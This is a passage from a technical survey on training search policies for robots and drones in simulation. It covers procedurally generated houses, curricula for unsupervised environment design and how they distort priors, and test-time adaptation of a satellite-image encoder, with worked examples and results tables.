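| With memory, best in the worst case | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Without memory, best on average | 1.5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Without memory, best in the worst case | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With memory, the robot can go left first and try the right wing only if the left one has no kitchen. To guard against the worst case, it can choose the first wing by coin toss instead. Without memory, it can't tell whether it has just arrived or just come back from a wing, so it has to choose left with the same probability every time. A probability of two thirds gives the best average, though it isn't ideal for either kind of house. The difference grows with repeated trips in the same house. Over ten trips to the kitchen, the robot visits 10.2 wings on average with memory and 18 without.

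*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that memory has this effect more generally. A policy's shortfall is the return it loses compared with the best policy for the real environment. With a finite number of contexts, the shortfall of the best randomised policy grows roughly with the square root of the episode's length, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Without memory, the policy may keep losing the same amount at every step. The proof assumes that the real environment is one of the training contexts and that the agent can always get from any state to any other in a limited time on average, which excludes a robot that can fall down the stairs.

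Their analysis also relates the two objectives. Suppose some policy has a shortfall of at most C in every context. The policy with the best mean return must then have a mean shortfall of at most C. No shortfall is negative, so its shortfall in a single context c is at most

C / ν(c)

In the kitchen example, the coin-tossing robot has C = 0.5, and houses with the kitchen on the right have probability ν = 0.2. The bound is therefore 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 extra visits in those houses, and the actual number is 1. When contexts vary continuously, ν(c) is replaced by the probability that a training context is close to the real one, and the bound gains a term for the remaining difference. If only 1% of the generated houses resemble the real one, the first term is 100C. Adding the wrong kind of variety can weaken the guarantee by making houses like the real one rarer.

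Maximising the worst case avoids this dependence on ν but is sensitive to faulty contexts. If a badly placed sofa makes the target unreachable in one generated house, every policy fails there, so the worst case is the same for good and bad policies. Minimising the largest shortfall from the best possible return in each house solves this problem, because every policy has zero shortfall in an impossible house, but it requires knowing those best returns. Training for the mean needs only sampled episodes. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that, in practice, any reinforcement learning algorithm can approximate the solution while the simulator keeps drawing new contexts.

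### How ProcTHOR builds a house

Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, created a widely used house generator at the Allen Institute for AI. It builds a house in stages:

1. Choose one of 16 room specifications, such as a bedroom with a bathroom, a kitchen and a living room.
2. Form the outer walls by cutting pieces from a simple shape, divide the interior into rooms, and add doors and lights.
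3. Place large objects on the floor, leaving enough space for a robot to move. Objects that belong together, such as a table and four chairs, go in as a group.
4. Hang windows and pictures on the walls, and put small objects on tables and counters.
5. Give walls, floors and objects colours and textures that are plausible for their type.

In a contextual POMDP, the walls and furniture change where the robot can go (T_c), the placement of objects changes the initial state (μ_c), and colours and lighting change the observations (O_c). But in every generated house, a couch can appear in a living room but not in a bathroom, and a fridge stands against a wall. A policy can learn to rely on any such regularity, so the designer should keep those that also hold in real homes and vary the rest.

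The generator produced 10,000 houses in an hour on one workstation. To test the effect of the number of houses, Deitke and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sets of different sizes, each time until it succeeded in 80% of training searches. They tested each trained network, without further training, in four other collections of simulated rooms. Artists designed the rooms in ArchitecTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, while RoboTHOR contains apartments made of wall panels and HM3D contains scans of real homes.

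| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | AI2-iTHOR | HM3D (scans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3% | 8.5% | 28.7% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 18.6% | 20.9% | 42.0% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 17.2% | 33.1% | 53.0% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 27.0% | 44.5% | 64.9% | 9.7% |

Training in more generated houses helped greatly in the designed rooms, but in the scanned homes 10,000 houses were no better than 100. The generator's surfaces are clean, and it never produced any that looked like the scanned ones. Further training in scanned homes raised success there from 9% to 53%.

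### PoliFormer on two robots

Two years later, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained *PoliFormer*, a much larger policy, in ProcTHOR houses and ran it on real robots without further training. It uses no map or depth camera. At each step, DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large collection of photographs, turns the colour image into numerical features. A transformer combines these features with the name of the target into a single vector. A second transformer processes this vector and all earlier ones from the same search, and its output determines the next action.

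Zeng and colleagues keep the encoder's weights frozen throughout training, which they consider important for transfer. If the weights changed, the encoder could adapt to the look of the simulator, as the simulator-trained detectors in the previous section did. Unlike a recurrent network, the transformer memory keeps every earlier step available, but it needs more computation as the search goes on. Storing intermediate results reduced the computation enough to make reinforcement learning practical over hundreds of millions of steps. This training took 4.5 days on 32 graphics processors.

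The reward is 10 for finding the target and −0.01 for each step, plus a bonus whenever the robot gets closer to the target than it has been before in that search. The bonus depends on the target's true position, privileged information that the policy never receives as an input.

On Stretch, the robot used in the previous section's six-home test, the researchers compared PoliFormer with a policy from *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) trained to copy shortest paths to the target. On LoCoBot, a smaller robot, they compared it with the earlier ProcTHOR policy. The 95% intervals in the table assume that the searches are independent.

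| Robot | Policy | Houses available in training | Successful searches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch | SPOC | 150,000 | 9 of 18 (50%) | 29–71% |
| Stretch | PoliFormer | 150,000 | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 61–94% |
| LoCoBot | ProcTHOR policy | 10,000 | 4 of 15 (26.7%) | 11–52% |
| LoCoBot | PoliFormer | 10,000 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 55–93% |

If the two policies on a robot were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time for Stretch and 1% for LoCoBot. Each robot's searches began from only three positions, so performance in a new home is more uncertain than the intervals suggest. On LoCoBot, PoliFormer also found more targets than Phone2Proc, a policy trained on a reconstruction of the test home, but chance could easily explain the difference of 12 to 10.

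PoliFormer shows that an end-to-end policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation can work in a real home. Gervet and colleagues had suspected that reinforcement learning made their policies overfit to the simulator, so the difference in transfer must come partly from how and where the policy trains. The success rates are not comparable, because PoliFormer's Stretch policy had 600 steps and could stop up to two metres from the target, while the earlier test allowed 200 steps and one metre.

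### What the improvement came from

Neither robot comparison supports attributing PoliFormer's results to the 150,000 houses, because PoliFormer and the earlier policy had the same number of houses available on each robot. PoliFormer differed from SPOC in its learning method and amount of practice, and from the ProcTHOR policy in its encoder and memory. No robot test isolated any of these differences, and Zeng and colleagues never varied the number of houses, even in simulation.

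They did vary the network in simulation, always with the LoCoBot robot and the same 10,000 houses.

| Image encoder | Memory | New ProcTHOR houses | ArchitecTHOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | recurrent, 1 layer | 67.7% | 55.8% |
| DINOv2, small | recurrent, 1 layer | 73.1% | 60.8% |
| DINOv2, small | recurrent, 3 layers | 73.6% | 59.8% |
| DINOv2, small | transformer, 1 layer | 77.2% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, small | transformer, 3 layers | 80.4% | 63.9% |
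| DINOv2, larger | transformer, 3 layers | 82.4% | 68.3% |

The last four versions also use a transformer to combine the image with the target's name. Replacing the older encoder, CLIP, with DINOv2 raised success by about five points in both sets of houses. Replacing three recurrent layers with three transformer layers added 6.8 points in new ProcTHOR houses and 4.1 in ArchitecTHOR. So both the encoder and the memory affect success when the houses stay the same, at least in simulation.

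Increasing SPOC's shortest-path demonstrations from 100,000 to 2.3 million did little to improve its success rate in simulation, which was 57% averaged over 16 repeated evaluations, compared with 82.5% for PoliFormer. Zeng and colleagues suspect that such demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake, a gap in training like the one in the image-guessing task.

Recognition explains another part of the difference. When the researchers gave SPOC the output of Detic, a general-purpose object detector, its successes on the real robot rose from 9 to 15 of 18, the same as PoliFormer's without a detector. PoliFormer with Detic succeeded in 16. This agrees with the detector results in the previous section. These trials give little evidence that PoliFormer's more elaborate training helps a robot that has a good detector.

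### Realistic rooms and random rooms

Research from autumn 2026 directly tests which kinds of variation help. *SceneBloom* (Liu, Qin and Wan, 2026) generates rooms using an image model that has learned from many pictures how people arrange furniture. A vision-language model first divides the room into zones, such as a sleeping area and a desk area, and lists the furniture for each. The image model draws each zone, and the system converts the drawing into a 3D layout. Because the conversion introduces errors, the system records relations from the drawing, such as a chair facing its desk, then moves overlapping objects apart and restores any relations that the moves broke.

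The researchers used these rooms to train an exploration policy for a modular, map-based system like those in the previous section. They compared four sources of houses, with the same number of houses and the same amount of training for each. In the randomised source, the furniture from SceneBloom's rooms stood at random positions and angles. In the text-planned source, a language model chose the positions without a drawing. All the tests were simulated, in 36 scanned homes from HM3D. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

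| Source | 40 houses | 80 houses | 120 houses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | – | 29.7% |
| Real scans | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.9% | 33.0% |
| Randomised | 32.5% | 32.7% | 33.5% | 32.9% |
| Text-planned | 34.0% | 34.1% | 34.4% | 34.2% |
| SceneBloom | 34.7% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 35.3% |

Training in SceneBloom's houses improved on the untrained policy by 5.6 points. This is 1.7 times the gain from real scans, but the difference is only 2.3 points. The untrained policy already succeeds in 29.7% of searches because the map, detector and path planner handle much of the search. Random placement removed the whole advantage over real scans, although training still improved the policy by 3.2 points.

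One explanation is that a policy can use the arrangement of furniture to choose where to search. For example, the position of a bed may help predict where the rest of the furniture is. Random placement removes this information, as randomising the doormats did in the two-room search.

Random furniture also blocks paths through the house. In the sets of 80 houses, the largest connected area covered 98.4% of the walkable floor in SceneBloom's houses and 86.7% in the randomised ones. A robot that starts in a cut-off part of a house can practise only short searches there. The experiment had no control with random furniture and a connected floor, so it can't separate this effect from the loss of realistic arrangement.

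Training in generated houses beat training in real scans in a test on scans. This may be partly because the policy sees only a map, so the rendered look of the rooms matters less than it would for PoliFormer. The generated houses also gave the policy more practice at finishing a search. With 80 houses, it ended 91.9% of its training searches by deciding to stop, compared with 75.0% in the scans, where more searches ran out of time. The result therefore applies to a short training budget of two million steps, and longer training might favour the scans.

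The gains were smaller for a policy that works from camera images and had already trained on scans. Before any additional training, it succeeded in 48.3% of 864 searches in scanned homes. Additional training in SceneBloom's rooms raised this to 48.6%, while more training on the original scans lowered it to 47.6%. Liu and colleagues suspected that their rooms were too easy, because the robot could usually see the target by turning on the spot. Adding tall wardrobes to block the view raised success to 49.5%, for a total gain of 1.2 points, or about 11 more successful searches. When they kept the wardrobes but placed the other furniture at random, success was 48.3%, so hiding the target helped only in a coherent room.

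Even with wardrobes, the target stayed hidden after a full turn in only 16% of training searches, compared with 59% of test searches. The generated rooms looked plausible but differed from real homes in how often they hid the target, which matters for search.

### Checking that houses work

*EnvDreamer* (Swain, Han and Torralba, 2026) uses language models to write programs that build scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. Automatic checks then reject scenes in which objects overlap, rooms are cut off or tasks are impossible, leaving a dataset of 20,000 scenes. The researchers also trained policies on unchecked scenes, which separates the effect of scene quality from the effect of scene quantity.

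| Training scenes | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | AI2-iTHOR | HM3D (scans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unchecked | 23.1% | 40.5% | 68.9% | 7.3% |
| 10,000 checked | 27.3% | 47.2% | 72.6% | 8.4% |
| 20,000 unchecked | 28.7% | 49.8% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| 20,000 checked | 32.9% | 56.8% | 76.9% | 9.7% |

Checking helped on every benchmark at both sizes. Swain and colleagues conclude that 10,000 checked scenes do at least as well as 20,000 unchecked ones, but their figures for the checked scenes are slightly lower on all four benchmarks. Checking may still be a better choice than doubling the number of scenes, depending on how many rejected scenes the generator has to replace.

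Swain and colleagues also report that EnvDreamer's 20,000 scenes beat ProcTHOR's 10,000 houses by about one point on most benchmarks. The difference is mostly within the reported error, and EnvDreamer had twice as many scenes. The scores may also not be comparable. Swain and colleagues say the policies were fine-tuned on each benchmark before testing, but several of the ProcTHOR scores are identical to those that Deitke and colleagues published for policies without fine-tuning.

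Swain and colleagues varied layouts, objects, materials and lighting, and made sure the scenes worked, but a simple image-based policy's success rate in scanned homes remained below 10%, as it had with ProcTHOR. These results suggest that a generator needs to vary appearance in the ways that simulated images differ from those the robot will see, or that the policy needs an encoder less sensitive to those differences.

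### Houses built around a policy's failures

SceneBloom and EnvDreamer produce the same houses whatever the policy can already do. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, instead generate houses for one policy at a time with a method called WEDGE:

1. Run the policy in many generated houses and record which searches succeed.
2. Show a language model 15 successes and 15 failures, and ask it for measurable features that might explain the difference.
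3. Test each feature on all the recorded searches, and keep it only if it predicts failure and adds something to the features already kept.
4. Take the feature with the largest effect, and generate searches in the range where the policy does badly by moving the target, the starting point or the walls.
5. Run the policy five times on each new search, and keep those in which it succeeds two or three times.
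6. Train the policy on the searches that remain.

For one policy, the feature most strongly related to success was the "blind-path ratio", the share of the shortest route that the robot has to travel before the target comes into view. Success rates differed by 37.3 percentage points between the thirds of searches with the lowest and highest ratios. The filter in step 5 favours searches of medium difficulty. If the policy succeeds half the time on a given search, the chance of two or three successes in five runs is 62.5%, compared with 8% if it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time.

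Zhang and colleagues tried the method on three agents. The first was a ProcTHOR policy trained by reinforcement learning, which continued to train in the new houses. The second, Uni-NaVid, had been trained in scanned homes and now learned from its own successful searches in generated ones. The third was Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers could not change its weights, so they added one successful search to its instructions as an example. For each agent, two controls used the same amount of new material, one chosen at random and the other chosen only because the agent had found it difficult.

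| Agent | Test | Before | Random | Difficult | WEDGE, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR policy | ProcTHOR | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% |
| Uni-NaVid | ProcTHOR | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Uni-NaVid | HM3D (scans) | 69.2% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 71.4% |
| Gemini | ProcTHOR | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemini | HM3D (scans) | 57.9% | 58.0% | 60.9% | 63.5% |

WEDGE beat the better control in every row, by 1.4 to 3.0 points. The evidence is strongest for the ProcTHOR policy, which the researchers tested on 1,550 searches. They tested Gemini on only 300 in each setting, so WEDGE's 2.6-point lead with Gemini in scanned homes amounts to about eight searches. A second round of diagnosis and training raised every success rate further, to 73.4% for Uni-NaVid in scanned homes, but the controls had no second round for comparison. All of these tests, like SceneBloom's, took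 place in simulators.

Targeting the policy's weakness helped more than the filter did. The ProcTHOR policy reached 84.4% when trained on all 4,215 searches that matched its weakness, and 85.4% when trained on only the 668 that passed the filter in step 5. Generating new houses also helped more than selecting searches from existing ones. Uni-NaVid scored 49.2% on ProcTHOR after training on existing searches that matched its weakness, 51.3% after training on newly generated ones, and 54.5% after training on both.

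Uni-NaVid lost five points with random houses, which shows that more variety can do harm when an agent learns only from its successful searches. Those searches are probably the easier ones, so the agent gets little practice at travelling far without seeing the target. WEDGE corrects this imbalance by making long routes with the target out of sight more common in training. The ProcTHOR policy was also trained on houses from the original distribution, which limits the opposite risk of learning to expect difficult cases more often than they occur.

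## Choosing training environments: how a curriculum can teach the wrong odds

WEDGE, which builds houses that target a policy's weaknesses, is one of many methods for unsupervised environment design (UED), in which an algorithm chooses the environments, or levels, where an agent trains. The algorithm keeps changing the levels as the agent improves, and the resulting sequence is called a curriculum. A curriculum can teach skills that random levels seldom require. But it also changes how often the agent meets each context, and when the context is hidden, this can teach the agent the wrong action.

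### Regret as a guide

Most UED methods look for levels in which the agent has high regret, the return it loses against the best policy for that level:

Regret_c(π) = J_c(π*_c) − J_c(π)

Here π*_c is the best policy for context c. An impossible maze has zero regret, like the impossible houses in the previous section, so the search avoids it.

The best policy for each level is usually unknown, so the regret has to be estimated. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which trains a second agent for the estimate. Both agents play the same level, and the estimate is the second agent's return minus the first's. A third network designs the levels and is trained to maximize this difference.

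Most later methods do not use a trained designer. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates levels at random, stores those with high estimated regret and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels.

Agents are usually tested zero-shot in hand-designed mazes. Replay has generally done better than networks trained to design mazes. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), a network that laid out whole mazes in advance did much worse than every other method, probably because its mazes were too similar. However, *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compared methods including plain domain randomisation and found that most did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes.

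### Apples and bananas

In these mazes the agent can eventually see where the goal is. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when part of the context stays hidden. In their fruit-choice task, the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking locked doors until they open, and in the last room it eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the agent observes nothing that indicates which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana and 0 for the wrong fruit. In the real distribution, the apple is correct in 70% of levels.

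If the apple is correct in a fraction q of levels, an agent that always reaches the fruit earns an average of 3q from apples and 10(1 − q) from bananas. The two are equal when q = 10/13, or about 0.77.

| Share of levels where the apple is correct | Always eat the apple | Always eat the banana |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| 70% (real) | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| 77% | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 85% | 2.55 | 1.50 |

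The agent should therefore eat the banana, but a curriculum that selects for high regret can teach it to eat the apple. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 in apple levels and 0 in banana levels, so the curriculum picks apple levels. Once these make up more than 77% of training, eating the apple earns more, and the agent switches to apples. It then earns an average of 2.1 in the real distribution instead of 3. Its regret is now 10 in banana levels and 0 in apple levels, so the curriculum switches to banana levels.

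More generally, a policy trained to maximise its average return learns to act as if

P(c | h) ∝ p_train(c) · P(h | c)

where h is its history. The training frequencies p_train(c) become its prior, so a curriculum that changes them causes prior shift. If the history is enough to identify the context, the prior makes no difference, provided that the context still appears in training. In the fruit task, the history says nothing about the correct fruit, and the prior decides the matter alone.

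Jiang and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps. Under PLR, the share of apple levels swung widely, and the agent did worst. Domain randomisation kept the share at 70%, but the agent struggled to get through the rooms and its average return levelled off at about 1. The best agent trained on a curriculum that chose the rooms by regret but drew the correct fruit at the real odds. It learned to eat the banana consistently and solved levels with more rooms. PLR did less harm when the researchers set the real share of apple levels further from 77%, because it then took a larger shift to change the best choice.

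### SAMPLR: hard levels with realistic odds

An agent that needs practice with rare cases gets little of it when training draws the hidden feature at its real odds. Jiang and colleagues showed this with a simulated racing car and black ice, which the agent cannot see and on which it can neither brake nor accelerate. Each track has its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with an average of about 6%. Only about one track in 2,100 has a rate above 40%. An agent that trains at these odds gets almost no practice on very icy tracks, while one that trains mostly on ice may learn to drive too cautiously everywhere.

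Their method, SAMPLR (sample-matched PLR), lets the curriculum choose the icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them:

1. Choose a stored track with high estimated regret and let the agent drive on it.
2. At each step, use Bayes' rule and the real distribution of ice to estimate how icy the rest of the track is, given the tiles the car has already crossed.
3. Copy the car's exact position and motion into a second simulator, and redraw the ice on the tiles ahead according to this estimate.
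4. Carry out the agent's action in the second simulator, and train the policy on the reward and next state that result.
5. Continue on the original track, and use the redrawn steps to update its regret score.

If k of the first n tiles were icy, the expected share of ice ahead is (1 + k)/(16 + n). Suppose the curriculum picks a track that is half ice, and 10 of the first 20 tiles are icy. The redrawn track is on average 6% ice before the first tile and 31% ice after those 20 tiles. The agent thus gets into situations that only an icy track produces, but learns to expect as much ice ahead as it should after the same start in the real distribution.

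The researchers tested the agents on Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | PLR | PLR with ice at real odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
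| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as the best alternative on the real distribution and twice as well as any other method at 40% ice. Above 40%, every agent did badly. Ordinary PLR did worst in every row. It showed its agent less ice than domain randomisation did, because clear tracks allow higher returns and an agent can therefore lose more return on them. A designer therefore can't assume that a regret-seeking curriculum will oversample difficult contexts.

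The experiment tested SAMPLR under ideal conditions. The second simulator was a perfect copy of the first, and it had an exact count of the icy tiles, whereas the driver has to infer ice from how the car moves. A learned model of the track would introduce errors that were absent from this test.

### Where the true odds come from

SAMPLR needs a simulator that can start from any state, as well as the real frequencies of the hidden feature. Jiang and colleagues point out that these frequencies are often known in advance, either because the task specifies them, as in games of chance, or because someone has collected data. Weather records could supply them for ice. Otherwise, the designer can estimate them from a sample of real cases, even during training. *DRED* (2024) assumes access to such a sample, in the form of a limited set of real levels. It generates similar levels and uses the curriculum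 to choose among them, which limits how far the training levels depart from the real ones.

The required sample size depends on how close the real odds are to the point where the best action changes. In the fruit task, the designer only needs to know whether the apple is correct in more or less than 77% of levels. If the true share is 70%, a sample of 20 levels would point to the wrong fruit about 24% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 8% of the time.

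Without any sample, the designer can limit the largest regret. An agent that eats the apple with probability 3/13 has an expected regret of 30/13, or about 2.3, whichever fruit is correct. Always eating the banana risks a regret of 3, and always eating the apple risks 10. At the real odds, the mixed policy earns 2.79, only 0.21 less than the best policy, although the gap will be larger in other tasks. The designer can also give the agent a way to find out the context, like the sensor in the detector grid, so that its prior matters less.

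Knowing how the parts of a task influence one another can also help, even without any frequencies. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a condition on the causal diagram that guarantees a training task has the same optimal decision rules as the target task. Its algorithm builds a curriculum from tasks that meet this condition.

### Regret that no policy can remove

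An agent that was told the correct fruit would earn 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 on average. An agent that always eats the apple earns 2.1, so its average regret is 3. Switching to bananas would remove 0.9 of this, but the other 2.1 would remain under any policy, because the agent isn't told which fruit is correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that average regret is always the sum of a shortfall from the best available policy and an irreducible part.

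*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that hidden context causes unavoidable regret only when the situations the agent can't tell apart have no optimal action in common. A regret-seeking curriculum can stall on such levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm has the goal, and earns 1 for choosing the right arm and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do against both possibilities is to toss a coin, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1. The curriculum can also choose ordinary mazes, which the agent could learn to solve, but their reward and regret are both at most 0.9. The curriculum therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn.

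Their remedy, ReMiDi, runs the curriculum in rounds:

1. Train on high-regret levels for a fixed number of steps.
2. Set those levels aside, along with any that look the same to the agent from start to finish.
3. Look for high regret among the remaining levels, and train the policy only on histories that could not have occurred in the levels set aside.
4. Repeat for a few rounds.

The third step protects what the agent learned earlier. Beukman and colleagues prove that if each round reaches equilibrium, the policy keeps the lowest possible worst-case regret over all levels, and later rounds can only maintain or improve the worst case among the remaining levels.

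In one experiment the agent pulls one of 64 levers, and only one is correct. In visible levels the agent is shown the correct lever, and it earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In hidden levels the agent isn't shown the correct lever, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing in a hidden level gives an average regret of 19.7, while regret in a visible level can't exceed 2. So PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on hidden levels, and its agent then failed even when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent did as well as PLR's in hidden levels and always chose correctly in visible ones. After training on a mixture of ordinary mazes and T-mazes, ReMiDi's agent also solved more ordinary mazes.

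Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain unavoidable regret, which they note had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. ReMiDi must also determine whether a given history could have occurred in an earlier level, which may be impractical in complex environments.

ReMiDi doesn't correct the odds, either. If the goal were in the left arm of 90% of real T-mazes, always going left would earn 0.8 on average, but ReMiDi would still choose each arm half the time. SAMPLR would learn to go left, but its guarantee assumes that every real context continues to appear in training, and Beukman and colleagues show that a regret-seeking curriculum may drop some. A task in which the curriculum both distorts the odds and drops contexts would need both corrections.

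### Choosing levels the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues questioned whether methods like PLR measure regret, and tested the two common estimates of it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal. Both estimates depend on the agent's predictions of its return, which are unreliable when it sees little of its surroundings. The estimates correlated more closely with the agent's success rate than with how much it could still learn, so the agent did much of its training in levels it had already mastered.

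They proposed to select levels by learnability instead:

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate in the level. The score is 0 if the agent always or never succeeds and highest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), typically tries out 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains on an equal mixture of these and new random levels. In mazes, it clearly beat PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation on each method's own worst solvable levels.

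Learnability doesn't solve the problems of hidden context. An agent that tosses a coin in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the T-maze gets the highest possible learnability score although there is nothing to learn. In the fruit task, suppose the agent always eats the apple but reaches the last room only half the time. Apple levels then score 0.25 and banana levels 0. The selected half of training is all apple levels and the random half is 70% apple levels, so apple levels make up 85% of training. At that share, eating the apple is the better choice, so the curriculum reinforces the agent's mistake. A regret-seeking curriculum would at least have shifted training toward banana levels.

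Later work has widely adopted learnability, but it has not been the best score in every setting. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to select levels, and *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) applies it to reasoning questions. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends it to tasks with more than two outcomes and introduces a curriculum that provably converges when it uses exact regret and a fixed set of levels. In mazes, where regret could be calculated exactly, the practical version of this method produced the most robust agents when it used regret as its score. In a more varied set of grid-world tasks, it beat earlier methods only when it used learnability.

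Mead and colleagues added keys and locked doors to the mazes. Few random mazes require the key, and SFL did poorly. They suggest that success rate is too crude because it ignores everything that happens before the episode ends. Their score is high when an episode turns out much worse than the agent's highest estimate during it, and zero for mazes the agent has never solved. The score improved both PLR and ACCEL, but it worked best with a trained designer that builds the maze as the agent explores it, so it is easier to tell which parts caused difficulty. The designer's advantage grew in larger mazes, but training took about four times as long.

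A curriculum may also stall because the network has lost some of its ability to learn. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated physics puzzles. On the most complex puzzles, PLR kept prioritising levels with low learnability, as it would if their regret were unavoidable. But the network's weights were also growing, and its value estimates had become worse at ranking outcomes. The researchers limited the size of the weights and had the network predict a distribution over ranges of value instead of a single number. These changes improved performance under PLR, ACCEL, SFL and domain randomisation without altering how any of them chose levels.

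## Searching from satellite images: correcting the model during the search

A badly chosen curriculum can teach an agent the wrong probabilities, but the search provides evidence for correcting them. If a drone's model predicts bears in meadows and the drone sees one in dense forest, that is a reason to raise the predicted probability of bears in the rest of the forest. An agent can respond to such evidence with fixed weights, as the racing policy did when it estimated which car it was driving. In test-time adaptation, the agent changes a network's weights during the search. *Search-TTA* (Tan, Shailesh and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated drone that looks for animals and plants using satellite images too coarse to show them.

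### From a photograph to a map of likely places

The targets are wildlife sightings from iNaturalist, a website where people record what they have seen and where. The dataset has 437,000 satellite images for training and 4,000 for validation. Each image covers about 2.56 km by 2.56 km, and each validation image averages about three sightings of the same kind of organism. The drone moves over a grid of 24 by 24 cells, each about 107 metres across, and must visit a cell to find out whether it contains a target. In 256 steps it can explore about 44% of the grid.

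The drone therefore knows the terrain from the start but not which parts of it hold the target. To make a first guess, it uses CLIP, a model whose developers trained it to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a satellite version of CLIP's image encoder. It produces a vector z_i for each of the 24 by 24 patches of the satellite image, and its training moved each patch's vector closer to those of ground-level photographs of species seen there. At the start of a search, the user supplies a photograph of the target, which a second encoder turns into a vector y. The score of patch i is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

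P_i = (z_i · y) / (|z_i| |y|)

The scores form a map of likely places. They probably also reflect where people go, since people record bears only in places they visit.

A planner trained by reinforcement learning uses this map to choose the drone's route. Its reward favours high-scoring places and penalises distance, but includes nothing for finding a target. Rewarding finds had led to inefficient routes, possibly because targets are so rare. Without that reward, the planner has little incentive to search low-scoring places, so it searches poorly when the map is wrong.

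### Turning finds and misses into a new map

Search-TTA corrects the map as follows:

1. Before the search, group the satellite patches into at most four clusters with similar vectors. These regions roughly correspond to kinds of terrain, such as forest or water.
2. During the search, record a find or a miss for every cell the drone observes.
3. Every 20 steps, reset the satellite encoder to its base weights, the ones it had before the search.
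4. For each region, calculate how much a miss should count, given how much of the region the drone has explored.
5. Adjust the encoder's weights slightly to fit all the finds and misses so far, and compute a new map.
6. Let the planner, whose own weights stay fixed, continue with the new map.

The fifth step uses a Poisson process, a standard model of points scattered over an area. Its intensity λ(x) is the expected number of targets per unit of area at place x. In a tiny cell of area Δ, the probability of no target is e^(−λΔ), and the probability of one is λΔ · e^(−λΔ). Multiplying these over all the cells, taking the logarithm and dropping a constant gives the log-likelihood of finding targets at x_1, x_2 and so on in a searched area A:

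Σ_i log λ(x_i) − ∫_A λ(x) dx

The sum rewards a map for high intensity where the drone found targets. The integral penalises high intensity across the searched area, so a map can't do well by predicting targets everywhere. Search-TTA treats its scores as the intensity and adds two weights:

L(λ) = Σ_i α_pos · log λ(x_i) − ∫_A α_neg(x) · λ(x) dx

The update moves the encoder's weights in the direction that increases L. (Written as a loss to be minimised, the objective is −L.) The weight for finds, α_pos, is 4. For misses in region r, the weight is

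α_neg = min(β (O_r/L_r)^γ, 1)

where L_r is the number of patches in the region and O_r is the number the drone has observed there. Suppose a forest covers 144 patches and the drone has observed 36 of them. With β = 1/9 and γ = 2, a miss in the forest has a weight of (1/9) · (1/4)² = 1/144, or about 0.007. After 72 patches the weight is 1/36, and after all 144 it is 1/9. With this β, the upper limit of 1 never comes into play.

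The initial weight is low because a few misses in a large forest are weak evidence about the rest of it. When Tan and colleagues set γ to 0, so that every miss had a weight of 1/9 from the start, the map's values for promising terrain dropped too early.

Changing the encoder's weights can also change the scores of cells the drone hasn't searched, whereas a simpler correction could change only the scores of searched cells. The encoder produces similar vectors for patches that look alike, so an update that raises the score of one patch of forest tends to raise the scores of others. The clusters only determine how much the misses count.

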